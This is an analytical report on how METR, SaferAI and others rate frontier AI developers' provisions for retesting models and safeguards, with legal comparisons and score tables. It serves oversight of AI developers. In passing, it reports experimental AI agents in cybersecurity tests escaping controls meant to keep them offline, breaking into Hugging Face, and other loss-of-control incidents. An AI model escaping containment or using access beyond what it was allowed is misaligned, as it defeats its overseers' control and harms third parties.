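# How outside analysts rate the reassessment provisions in frontier AI safety frameworks

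## What reassessment provisions are and how outsiders can judge them

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer of highly capable AI models sets out how it will identify, assess and limit the severe risks those models pose. The usual concerns are help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape their developers' control. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards or a halt. One such level is being able to guide a person with basic scientific training through making a known biological weapon. The company has to test a model to know whether it has crossed a threshold. A reassessment provision is any passage in a framework about when the company will again assess a model, its safeguards or the case for its safety.

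METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one that September. The practice spread at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish frameworks. Four more joined later. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists what the other eight had done. Six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published nothing, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

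Several outside groups, or raters, evaluate these documents. METR compares them without giving scores. The risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, the scorecard site AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute, which publishes an AI Safety Index, score or grade them.

### Why one assessment is not enough

If a company tests a model only once, just before release, the result goes out of date even if nobody changes the model itself. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), written to help developers comply with the European Union's AI Act, lists three changes that can raise a model's abilities after its assessment: further training, access to additional tools, and more computing power for each answer. For example, a model that could only describe a cyberattack when it was tested may be able to carry one out once someone connects it to a browser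 and a command line.

Safeguards also become less effective as users find and share phrasings that get past a model's refusals. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's study of the twelve published frameworks, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that new attack methods, or better software built around a model, can make new safeguards necessary even when the model's own capabilities haven't changed. The tests can also prove inadequate. If researchers find a better way to draw out a model's abilities, an earlier reassuring score becomes much less reliable.

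Models can also be dangerous before release, so an assessment done just before release can come too late. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

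### Five kinds of provision

Reassessment provisions differ mainly in what triggers a new assessment. The Code of Practice contains an example of each kind.

The simplest approach is to retest at fixed intervals. Under the Code, developers send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. A developer can instead retest after a set change in capability or in compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. For example, it might rerun its automated tests each time training compute passes a chosen level. A framework's evaluation frequency is the interval or amount of change it sets for retesting.

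Testing on a fixed schedule and testing when compute grows by a set amount fail in different cases. Suppose a company quadruples the compute behind a model every three months and tests it every six. Compute then grows sixteenfold between tests, whereas a trigger set at fourfold growth would have required two tests in that time. But if the company stops training the model and outside programmers build better tools around it, training compute stays the same and only the schedule leads to a new test. Capability would be more relevant to track, but it is awkward to use as a trigger because a company has to test for a change in capability to learn that one has happened. In practice, that means running quick tests often to decide when to run the full ones.

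Safeguard monitoring means checking after release whether the protections still work. Stelling and colleagues distinguish this from capability testing. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign of how much risk a model poses, usually a test result. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable sign of whether a safeguard works well enough, such as the share of harmful requests that a filter blocks. In their scheme, once the KRI reaches a set level, the KCI must reach a matching one. Retesting a model's abilities updates the KRI but not the KCI, which still dates from the last safeguard test. The Code's examples of monitoring after release include bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws.

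All of this assumes a list of dangers to test for, but a model may be dangerous in a way that isn't on the list. Some provisions therefore commit a company to look for unlisted risks. The Code's version is open-ended testing, in which testers explore a model without a fixed script and watch for unexpected behaviours. SaferAI found this sort of commitment almost entirely missing from company frameworks.

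Finally, a company can promise to reopen its safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments that a safety case can rest on: the model lacks the dangerous ability, the safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm. A new tool can invalidate the first argument, and a newly discovered way to bypass the filters can invalidate the second. Under the Code, developers must write down in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, and revisit it if one of them occurs. This is the broadest of the five kinds of provision because it reopens the overall conclusion about risk as well as the latest test result.

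Provisions for revising the framework itself are separate from provisions for retesting models, though companies often place the two close together and word them similarly. A company can keep a promise to "review this policy annually" without running any new tests on a model. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026, but that history alone doesn't show how often Anthropic retested a model. In its inventory, METR treats evaluation frequency and policy updating as distinct elements, and found policy updating in all twelve frameworks but evaluation frequency in only nine.

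### The legal yardsticks

Two legal texts offer a standard that does not come from the raters. They work quite differently.

The Code of Practice is more detailed. Measure 1.2 requires developers who sign it to assess risk continuously throughout a model's life, including development. They run light tests, often automated, at "trigger points" defined by time, training compute, stage of development, user access or similar measures. They must describe and justify these points in their frameworks. They also monitor the model once it is on the market and take account of serious incidents. If the tests, monitoring or incidents raise concerns, they widen or deepen the assessment, or carry out the full process: identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, add safeguards and start again. At a minimum, developers must carry out a full assessment before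 a model goes on the market, though they need not repeat parts of earlier work that still hold.

A developer uses the Model Report to justify to the AI Office its decision to proceed. Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". The listed examples include a material change in the model's capabilities or use, a serious incident or near miss with the same or a similar model, and new evidence that the earlier tests were unsound. The deadline is loose, "a reasonable amount of time", unless the developer deliberately changes the model, in which case it must complete the new assessment before putting the changed version on the market.

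For a developer's most capable models, the six-month minimum also applies, with three exceptions. No update is due if the model's capabilities, its behavioural tendencies and the tools and access it has are all unchanged, if a more capable model will follow in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model already judged safe. Users can, however, learn to defeat an unchanged model's safeguards. On a plain reading, the first exception then removes the six-monthly duty and leaves only the "materially undermined" rule, which applies once the developer has grounds to think something is wrong. Whether it has such grounds depends on how well it monitors its safeguards.

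The Code is voluntary, and developers may show by other means that they comply with the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A signatory that skips an update breaks the Code, and the AI Office may then ask how else it complies with the Act. For the first year, the Office could do little about the answer. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures and impose fines (Gao, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The EU has postponed parts of the Act, but the delay covers "high-risk" systems, a separate category, and leaves the rules for general-purpose models in place (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement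 of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). It is less clear how actively the Office will use its powers. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of frontier models with annual revenue of $500 million or more. According to the passage of the statute that METR quotes, these developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess their capability thresholds. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) adds that they must review the framework at least once a year, explain how they revisit it, and publish any "material modification" within 30 days with a justification. The law does not define "material modification".

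That yearly deadline applies to the document. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check it. A retesting interval therefore becomes binding in California largely because a company has written it into its own framework. A company that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. This gives developers some reason to write vague commitments that are hard to break.

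Enforcement in California has so far been indirect. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI told Fortune (2026) it was confident it had complied. The attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its testing and monitoring, but the claims Xinhua lists are for public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which carry penalties of $2,500 each. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, found that SB 53 did not cover the summer's intrusion. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws that also deal with safety frameworks, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

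### What a rater can measure

A rater can check whether a framework contains a reassessment provision. This is the easiest thing to establish and for two readers to agree on, but it is a lenient test, because a sentence about testing "periodically" counts as much as a fixed three-month schedule.

Analysts can also rate how firm and how specific the provision is. Provisions often have both qualities, but some have only one. "We will reassess our models periodically" is firm but vague, because it commits the company to reassessing without saying when. "We may rerun these tests every three months" gives a specific interval but commits the company to nothing. Stelling and colleagues found discretionary wording, such as "may", "as appropriate" or "if deemed necessary", in most frameworks, even around decisions as large as pausing development. Scoring firmness and specificity takes judgement, so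 two careful raters can score the same paragraph differently.

Most people want to know whether the company carries the provision out, which can't be determined from the text of a framework. Stelling and colleagues list this among the limits of their own study. The evidence has to come from sources such as dated test results, reports published with each model, incident disclosures and regulators' files. Outsiders can spot a missing publication more easily than a missed internal test. For example, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in September 2026 that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models.

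In the California suit, the attorney general alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports a further allegation that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are roughly right, a rater working from public documents would have seen about a third of the incidents.

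### When a revision counts as a response

Developers often revise their frameworks, and raters publish often, so some revisions will follow criticisms by chance. If four conditions all hold, there is good reason to think a developer changed its framework because of a rater.

Outside criticism is more likely to have led to a revision if the developer says so in a changelog, a blog post or a public reply. The revision should also match a specific recommendation. If a rater asked for safeguard tests every three months, a new paragraph on the importance of safeguards does not match. The revision should have come after the criticism, soon enough for a connection to be plausible, and no other cause should explain it equally well.

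An acknowledgement from the company is the best evidence of the four and probably the rarest. The other three can make influence likely but cannot establish it, and timing alone is very weak evidence.

Ruling out other causes has become harder since 2025, because new laws require some of the same things that raters recommend. A company that added a yearly framework review in December 2025 may have been responding to its ratings, but SB 53 was about to require such a review, so the law is the better explanation. The same caution applies to changes that bring a framework into line with the Code around August 2025, when the AI Act's duties began, or August 2026, when the AI Office gained its powers. Incidents can also prompt revisions, as can a company's discovery that its model is close to a threshold. The clearest cases of a company responding to a rater will be changes that go beyond what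 any law requires and follow the rater's proposal in detail. The test also applies to revisions that weaken a provision, since a company that reads a criticism and does the opposite has, in a sense, responded to it.

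## METR's inventory of common elements

METR helped invent the kind of policy it now catalogues. In September 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals and was part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, it had been advising several parties on how a developer could tie its safety measures to test results. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five components of a good policy: the test results that would make it unsafe to continue, the protections needed, procedures for catching early warning signs, a readiness to pause if protections fall behind, and ways for outsiders to check that the company keeps its commitments.

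That post already contained a reason to retest. METR used "scaling" to cover better tools, prompting and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) as well as larger training runs, so a company could scale up a model without building a new one. But METR set no schedule, and counted how often to run the tests among a huge number of details still to work out. It also hoped that third parties would compare and criticise the policies, leading to better ones.

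### Four editions

METR began that comparison itself in August 2024. In the first edition of *Common Elements*, METR sorted passages from the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks under eight themes. A second edition in November 2024 included Anthropic's October revision. In March 2025 METR extended the inventory to twelve companies and added a table showing which frameworks contain each element. It also split the halting theme into separate elements for development and deployment, which brought the total to nine.

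The latest edition, dated 9 December 2025, covers the same twelve companies and quotes the Code of Practice and SB 53 below the companies' own passages. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications up to 5 November 2026, shows no later edition.

The nine elements are capability thresholds, security for model weights (the files that make up a trained model), deployment safeguards, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, capability elicitation (efforts to draw out everything a model can do), evaluation frequency, accountability, and policy updating. METR briefly defines each one, lists the companies whose frameworks contain it, and quotes the passages. In a footnote, METR describes the report as "descriptive, not prescriptive" and warns that a gap between a framework and the law does not prove a breach, since it may have missed a passage or the company may document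 its compliance elsewhere.

### Provisions for testing models again

In December 2025, METR found no evaluation frequency in the frameworks of Cohere, xAI and Nvidia. The passages it quotes from the other nine vary widely, and only those from Microsoft, Naver and Anthropic contain a fixed interval.

Microsoft runs a quick screening, which it calls a leading indicator assessment, during and after the main phase of training, and before deployment. It then repeats the screening at least every six months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. If a model shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft tests it more deeply and rates each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical.

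Naver, a South Korean internet company, says its goal is to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold. It suggests computing power as an indicator of that rise. The goal applies only to the risk of losing control of a system. Naver's framework treats misuse, such as help with biochemical weapons, as a separate risk.

Anthropic carries out preliminary assessments of "both new and existing models, as needed" to see whether a model is notably more capable than the last one it tested comprehensively. A model counts as notably more capable if its effective compute has grown at least fourfold, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods have accumulated. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the training methods, so doubling both quadruples it. Anthropic uses calendar time for the second threshold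 because it cannot measure those other improvements directly.

Google DeepMind and Amazon retest when a model changes, but neither sets a numerical threshold for the change. DeepMind assesses the first external release of a new frontier model, and later versions if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". It continues until it retires the model or releases a more capable one. Amazon retests deployed models before major updates that could meaningfully improve their capabilities. Each company decides for itself what counts as meaningful, although DeepMind says it uses automated benchmarks to do so.

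Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, must add a full system of dangerous-capability tests to its policy if a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. It must do this before it develops the model much further or releases it. The threshold determines when Magic must start testing for danger, but not when it must repeat the tests. Magic also reports its systems' current coding scores to its board every quarter, which is the closest it comes to a schedule. METR quotes this commitment under accountability.

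OpenAI's provision comes closest to reopening a safety case. Its framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, if no existing report on safeguards addresses that threshold's risks. One example is a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as letting users fine-tune it or releasing its weights, that makes the earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable". Those reports cover both capabilities and safeguards, so the framework can apply again when either part becomes out of date. It also covers minor updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) if their capabilities rise unexpectedly.

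In similar language, DeepMind says it reassesses more capable versions because a material change in capability may have undermined the justification for accepting the model's risks. This reason is narrower than the matching rule in the Code of Practice, because a newly discovered way around a model's filters is not a change in its capabilities.

The Meta and G42 passages describe how testing becomes more thorough, but not how often it happens. Meta runs initial tests on a "first checkpoint", a copy of the model saved during training, and tests further if the model performs well enough. G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, promises evaluations "throughout the model lifecycle", starting with public and in-house benchmarks. If its model scores below an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitely under the danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is under the threshold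 too. This presumption depends on the accuracy of the outside evaluation, and the passage doesn't cover what happens if someone later revises that evaluation.

The three frameworks without the element discuss testing or risk, but the relevant passages don't specify when the company will test a model again. Cohere bases its release decisions on final evaluations, and Nvidia interviews its engineers to detect early signs of danger. xAI lists steps it may take if it learns of an imminent threat, including temporarily shutting down the system.

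The inventory has no separate element for safeguard monitoring or the search for unlisted risks, though passages on both appear under other headings. Under deployment safeguards, the November 2024 edition quotes an Anthropic rule for models that need its stricter protections. The rule requires Anthropic to decide in advance what evidence would show that the system is operating within the accepted range of risk, and to review performance "on a reasonable cadence". The March 2025 edition quotes Naver's promise to monitor systems continuously after release. In the December edition, Amazon promises to evaluate safeguards before deployment, but the passage doesn't mention evaluating them again.

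Most of the passages on unlisted risks are in the material on policy updating. DeepMind may add new areas of risk after its yearly review. In 2024 OpenAI promised to "continually assess" whether it needed a new category of risk, and to watch for misuse that might point to one. METR does not count either kind of provision, so its table can't show how many companies have them.

### Models that stay the same after release

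Microsoft's provision is the clearest commitment to reassess an unchanged model after release. It uses the word "will", sets a maximum gap of six months, and has the stated purpose of measuring improvements that can happen after training. But the schedule covers only the quick screening, which measures capabilities rather than safeguards.

Anthropic's provision is more demanding in one respect, because it expressly includes existing models and can lead to a comprehensive assessment after six months. It is weaker in two others. The words "as needed" leave the preliminary check to Anthropic's judgement. The policy also compares each model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment. Once Anthropic has assessed a more capable successor, an older model still in use will rarely count as notably more capable, and the policy says that a model that doesn't needs no further testing.

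Naver's quarterly goal, if met, would also cover an unchanged model. G42 promises to test throughout the lifecycle, which presumably includes the period of use, but it sets no date. Meta and Magic don't say whether they would reassess an unchanged model.

OpenAI, DeepMind and Amazon wait for something to change before reassessing their models. In a passage METR quotes under capability elicitation, OpenAI says it regards any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, because the techniques keep improving. That is a good argument for retesting on a schedule, so it is a little odd that OpenAI's passage on timing doesn't set one.

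Nine frameworks have the element, but only Microsoft makes a firm promise with a deadline that clearly covers models that haven't changed. Anthropic also makes a promise with a deadline, but qualifies it.

The same passages can be used to check METR's own summary. In March 2025, METR wrote that evaluation typically takes place before deployment, during training and after deployment. In the December edition, METR lists the same three stages in its definition of the element, which it describes as "concrete timelines". The table below shows what each company says in the passages METR quotes on timing.

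| Company | During training | Before release | After release | Covers an unchanged model in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated, but covers new models | Existing models, as needed | Yes, with qualifications |
| OpenAI | If forecasts suggest a severe risk | Yes | If the deployment or its capabilities change significantly | No |
| Google DeepMind | After a training run, for example | Yes | For versions with meaningful new capabilities | No |
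| Naver | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, as a quarterly goal |
| Meta | On a first checkpoint | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Before major updates | No |
| Magic | At the end of a run | For models beyond the coding frontier | Not stated | No |
| G42 | "Throughout the model lifecycle" | "Throughout the model lifecycle" | "Throughout the model lifecycle" | Probably, but with no date |
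| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Every six months, for models in scope | Yes, with a quick screening |

The summary fits four of the twelve companies (DeepMind, Amazon, Microsoft and G42), and a fifth, OpenAI, if conditional testing during training counts. It fails to fit Meta partly because of where METR looked. Other passages show that Meta reviews a model's remaining risks before approving its release, so testing before release is part of its process. But none of the Meta passages on evaluation describes testing after release or states an interval. "After deployment" is also a loose description of what DeepMind and Amazon promise, since both retest only when they are changing the model.

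### How the first three frameworks changed

In August 2024, all three frameworks in the inventory set numerical thresholds for retesting. OpenAI promised to test whenever effective compute more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase, even in the middle of training, and every three months to catch other improvements. DeepMind was "aiming" to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Outsiders could compare these rules directly. For example, an increase in effective compute of a little over fivefold would have required two rounds of tests under OpenAI's rule, one under Anthropic's, and none under DeepMind's.

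By December 2025, only Anthropic still used numbers to specify when to reassess models, and its interval had doubled to six months, a change already in the November 2024 edition. OpenAI and DeepMind had replaced their numbers with descriptions of the kind of change that would prompt reassessment. DeepMind did so in stages. The March 2025 edition quotes its intention to test its most powerful models "regularly", and the December edition quotes its wording about meaningful new capabilities.

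Some of the newer wording is better. OpenAI's new text covers the case where it lets the public fine-tune an existing model, which a rule based on compute would miss. DeepMind's promise to assess the first external release of each new frontier model is firmer than a statement of aims. But an outsider can no longer tell from either document when the next test is due, which makes a missed test much harder to spot.

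METR's commentary did not reflect these differences. In both 2024 editions, METR wrote that all three frameworks required tests as compute grew and also at regular intervals. That was already generous to OpenAI, which had promised to test "continually" and "as often as needed" without naming an interval. METR dropped the sentence from later editions, but in the conclusion to the December 2025 edition it still says that companies will evaluate every substantially more capable model "at regular intervals", though only three of its excerpts contain an interval. The table marks evaluation frequency as present for Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind in both March and December 2025, so a company can remove every number from its provision and still be counted.

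### What the inventory can and cannot show

Two entries also changed without affecting the count of nine. In March 2025, METR marked evaluation frequency as present for xAI and absent for Meta, and in December it reversed both. xAI had replaced its draft framework in the meantime, which may explain the change in its entry. In the draft, xAI had said only that it intended to run its chosen benchmarks on future models before public release.

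Meta's text seems to have stayed the same. AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI governance documents, dates that version to 3 February 2025, before either edition of METR's inventory. In December, METR's index of published frameworks listed a later update for xAI but not for Meta. METR probably read the same passage differently nine months later, even though the question was simply whether a provision was present. The March reading better fits METR's own definition, under which a framework should give concrete timelines for when and how often tests take place.

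Policy updating is an even more lenient category, and METR found it in all twelve frameworks. Five companies commit to an interval. OpenAI and Amazon will review their frameworks at least once a year, G42 promises a yearly external review, and Microsoft will discuss improvements every six months. DeepMind promises to update its framework yearly, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework or its own compliance is falling short, and to check whether it has followed the framework.

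The other seven give no date, but METR gives them the same mark as the five that do. Anthropic says who must approve a change and promises a public changelog. Magic requires board approval, with advice from outside experts, to change its benchmark thresholds. It mentions only raising them, which would let more capable models through before the tests begin. Cohere says little more than that it will update its first version, and xAI says that it intends to publish updates.

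The quotations are more useful than the table. They let readers check METR's judgement, as with Meta, and compare the wording of twelve documents. The older editions also preserve provisions that companies have since replaced, such as DeepMind's earlier aim of three-month intervals. METR prints the Code of Practice and SB 53 alongside the company quotations, which makes it easier to see where a company promises less than a legal text specifies.

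Quoting a company's policy cannot show whether the company ran the tests, and METR does not claim that it can. The 2026 version of its index, *Published company policies*, states that listing documents "should not be considered an endorsement of their substance". METR hopes that making the documents accessible will lead to more comparison and critique. It leaves scoring to others, such as SaferAI, and publishes its own critiques separately, as in its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report.

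METR also has working ties to the companies in its inventory. It has partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and companies have given it access to their models and free use of them for its research. It offers to help developers write frameworks and has published example drafts. These ties are a reason not to treat the absence of criticism in *Common Elements* as approval, though they don't show that METR softened its reading, and anyone can check the quotations.

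The inventory is also a year old, and several of the frameworks have changed since. Anthropic has issued five new versions of its policy in 2026, and Meta has replaced the document that METR quoted with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) adds a section on identifying which high-risk capabilities to track, and thresholds for loss of control and harmful manipulation. The 2025 version, which METR used in its inventory, had thresholds only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy.

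## SaferAI's scores for retesting, safeguard monitoring and new risks

METR gives Microsoft's six-month deadline the same mark as Google DeepMind's promise to retest versions with "meaningful new capabilities", because both companies say something about when they will test again. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores the same twelve frameworks from 0% to 100%, so it can give a fixed schedule more credit than a loose description. It also scores whether a company keeps checking its safeguards after release and whether it looks for dangers not yet on its list, neither of which has its own element in METR's inventory.

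### From the first ratings to the 2026 paper

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, based on everything each company had made public, including research papers and system cards, the documents that developers release with a model to describe its tests and limitations. For the second round, published on 17 July 2025, SaferAI read only the frameworks. It scored them on 65 criteria and found that even companies known for stressing safety, such as Anthropic, were far from managing risk well, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic came first with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 22%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 18%. SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak".

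Anthropic and DeepMind both scored lower than in 2024, and OpenAI overtook DeepMind for second place. The lower scores are hard to interpret because SaferAI had stopped counting research and system cards, so a company could lose marks without changing its policy. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said that Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies. A company like that would score higher under the 2024 method than under the later one.

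Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the change. First, a framework formally commits a company to continuing a practice, whereas a system card may record something the company did once. For example, Anthropic described open-ended testing in a 2022 research paper, but if its framework doesn't mention the practice, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic still follows it. This argument is strong for reassessment, since a record of past tests doesn't commit a company to repeating them. Second, some companies publish much more than others, which would favour the larger ones. Third, system cards differ in detail even between models from the same developer.

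Stelling and colleagues published their study in December 2025 and revised it in March 2026. Its overall scores are close to those of July 2025. xAI fell from 18% to 16% after replacing its framework with one that uses "may" more often. Anthropic fell one point to 34%, but the study's full scoring table still lists 35%, so the difference is probably not meaningful. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, not version 3, released in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, so the study's scores describe the 2025 frameworks.

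### How SaferAI scores a framework

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from a risk-management scheme that Campos and other researchers proposed in 2025. The scheme adapts practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It has four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total score: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Most of the criteria on reassessment belong to risk treatment. Every criterion has a weight and a checklist of what a framework should contain.

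Much of the scheme depends on matching each threshold for a key risk indicator (KRI), usually a test result, with a threshold for a key control indicator (KCI), which measures the safeguards. SaferAI separates KCIs for containment, which cover the security of the model's weights, from KCIs for deployment, which cover misuse by users. For the most advanced models, it adds KCIs for assurance processes, which provide evidence that the model itself won't cause harm.

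KRIs don't have to measure the model. They can also track the world around it, for example how capable attackers have become.

The possible scores are 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the practice and 10% if it barely acknowledges it. A score of 50% means the framework describes the practice in reasonable detail but with important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. Stelling and colleagues made the steps smaller at the ends of the scale because distinguishing an absent practice from a barely mentioned one takes more precision. Between 25% and 75%, two readers who disagree by one step will differ by 25 points.

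A framework scores lower when its wording leaves the company discretion, so "we may consider" earns less than "we will". Stelling and colleagues argue that a framework should let staff, regulators and the public examine a company's plans before a danger appears, and that loose wording makes this harder. On some criteria, a commitment to outside audits can make up for weaker promises, because auditors can check what the company does.

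One researcher scored risk identification, analysis and treatment, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score, checking the reasoning and whether similar passages from different companies had received similar scores. The group continued reviewing until few disagreements remained. When a company changed its framework during the study, the researchers rescored the affected criteria and rechecked the other companies' scores for consistency. They read over 100 pages of frameworks and published more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggested improvements, so readers can challenge individual scores.

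SaferAI calls its criteria an "aspirational benchmark". Nuclear power and aviation developed their practices over decades, and SaferAI expected a young industry to score badly by comparison. A score of 20% is therefore more useful for comparing companies or kinds of provision than as a pass-or-fail grade.

### Overall results

The overall scores run from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Eight of the twelve companies score 20% or less.

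Stelling and colleagues also calculate a peer ceiling, the weighted score that a company would get if it adopted the best provision of any company on every criterion. They put the ceiling at 54% in the abstract and results, but at 51% in the discussion and conclusion. The difference comes from risk analysis and evaluation, where they give the ceiling as 39% in one place and 28% in the other. The higher figure fits their definition better, since the best marks within that dimension combine to 39%.

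With either figure, the ceiling is about three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by copying text that a competitor has already published, though copying the practice would be harder. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that SaferAI considers the most capable (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). This may mean that the leaders could learn from the others, or that a demanding promise is easier to make when a company's models are unlikely to test it. SaferAI mentions both explanations and doesn't choose between them.

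Eight of the criteria directly concern reassessment. The table gives their scores, in percent, from the paper's full scoring table. A few differ from the figures in the paper's text.

| Company | Evaluation frequency | Gains after training | Outside changes in risk | Safeguard monitoring | Outside review of monitoring methods | Outside repetition of safeguard tests | Finding new risks after release | Acting on new risks |
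|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 25 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| G42 | 50 | 0 | 10 | 25 | 25 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Meta | 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Google DeepMind | 10 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| Microsoft | 75 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Amazon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
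| Nvidia | 0 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Magic | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Naver | 90 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cohere | 0 | 0 | 10 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 0 |

### Evaluation frequency

To get full marks on evaluation frequency, a framework must describe a process for regularly repeating its tests, with the greatest possible effort to draw out the model's abilities. The schedule should depend on both time (for example, every six months) and growth in the effective compute used for training, and the company should explain why it chose it.

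SaferAI gives Anthropic 100%, as the only company it credits with both a fixed interval and a compute-based trigger for retesting. Naver gets 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Microsoft gets 75%, with a six-month interval but no compute-based trigger.

G42 and Magic score 50% each. G42 promises internal reports on its capability evaluations at least once every six months, which may explain its score. SaferAI interprets Magic's framework as a commitment to evaluate quarterly, but the quarterly commitment that METR quotes is only to report current coding scores to the board. Of the other seven companies, DeepMind scores 10%, and OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia and Cohere score 0%. SaferAI criticizes OpenAI's framework for leaving unclear how often the company runs evaluations during development and after deployment.

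The two highest scores look generous. Anthropic promises preliminary checks on existing models only "as needed", and Naver's quarterly schedule is a goal that covers only one risk, loss of control. Both might have lost marks under SaferAI's rule on discretionary wording. Microsoft's six-month promise is firmer but scores lower than either, so SaferAI seems to give more credit on this criterion for a complete schedule than for a binding one.

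The zeros for OpenAI and Amazon are harsh for a different reason. Both companies commit to testing again after certain changes, such as a significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model or a major update at Amazon. But the criterion is about regularly repeated testing, and a promise to test after a change doesn't cover a model that stays the same. The score alone doesn't distinguish OpenAI, which has a detailed rule about changes, from Cohere, which has no rule on when to retest.

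Stelling and colleagues also warn that they score whether a commitment exists, not how good the process behind it is. A company can earn credit for defining capability thresholds even if they are too high to catch a dangerous ability before release. Similarly, it could score well on frequency by repeating an easy test every three months.

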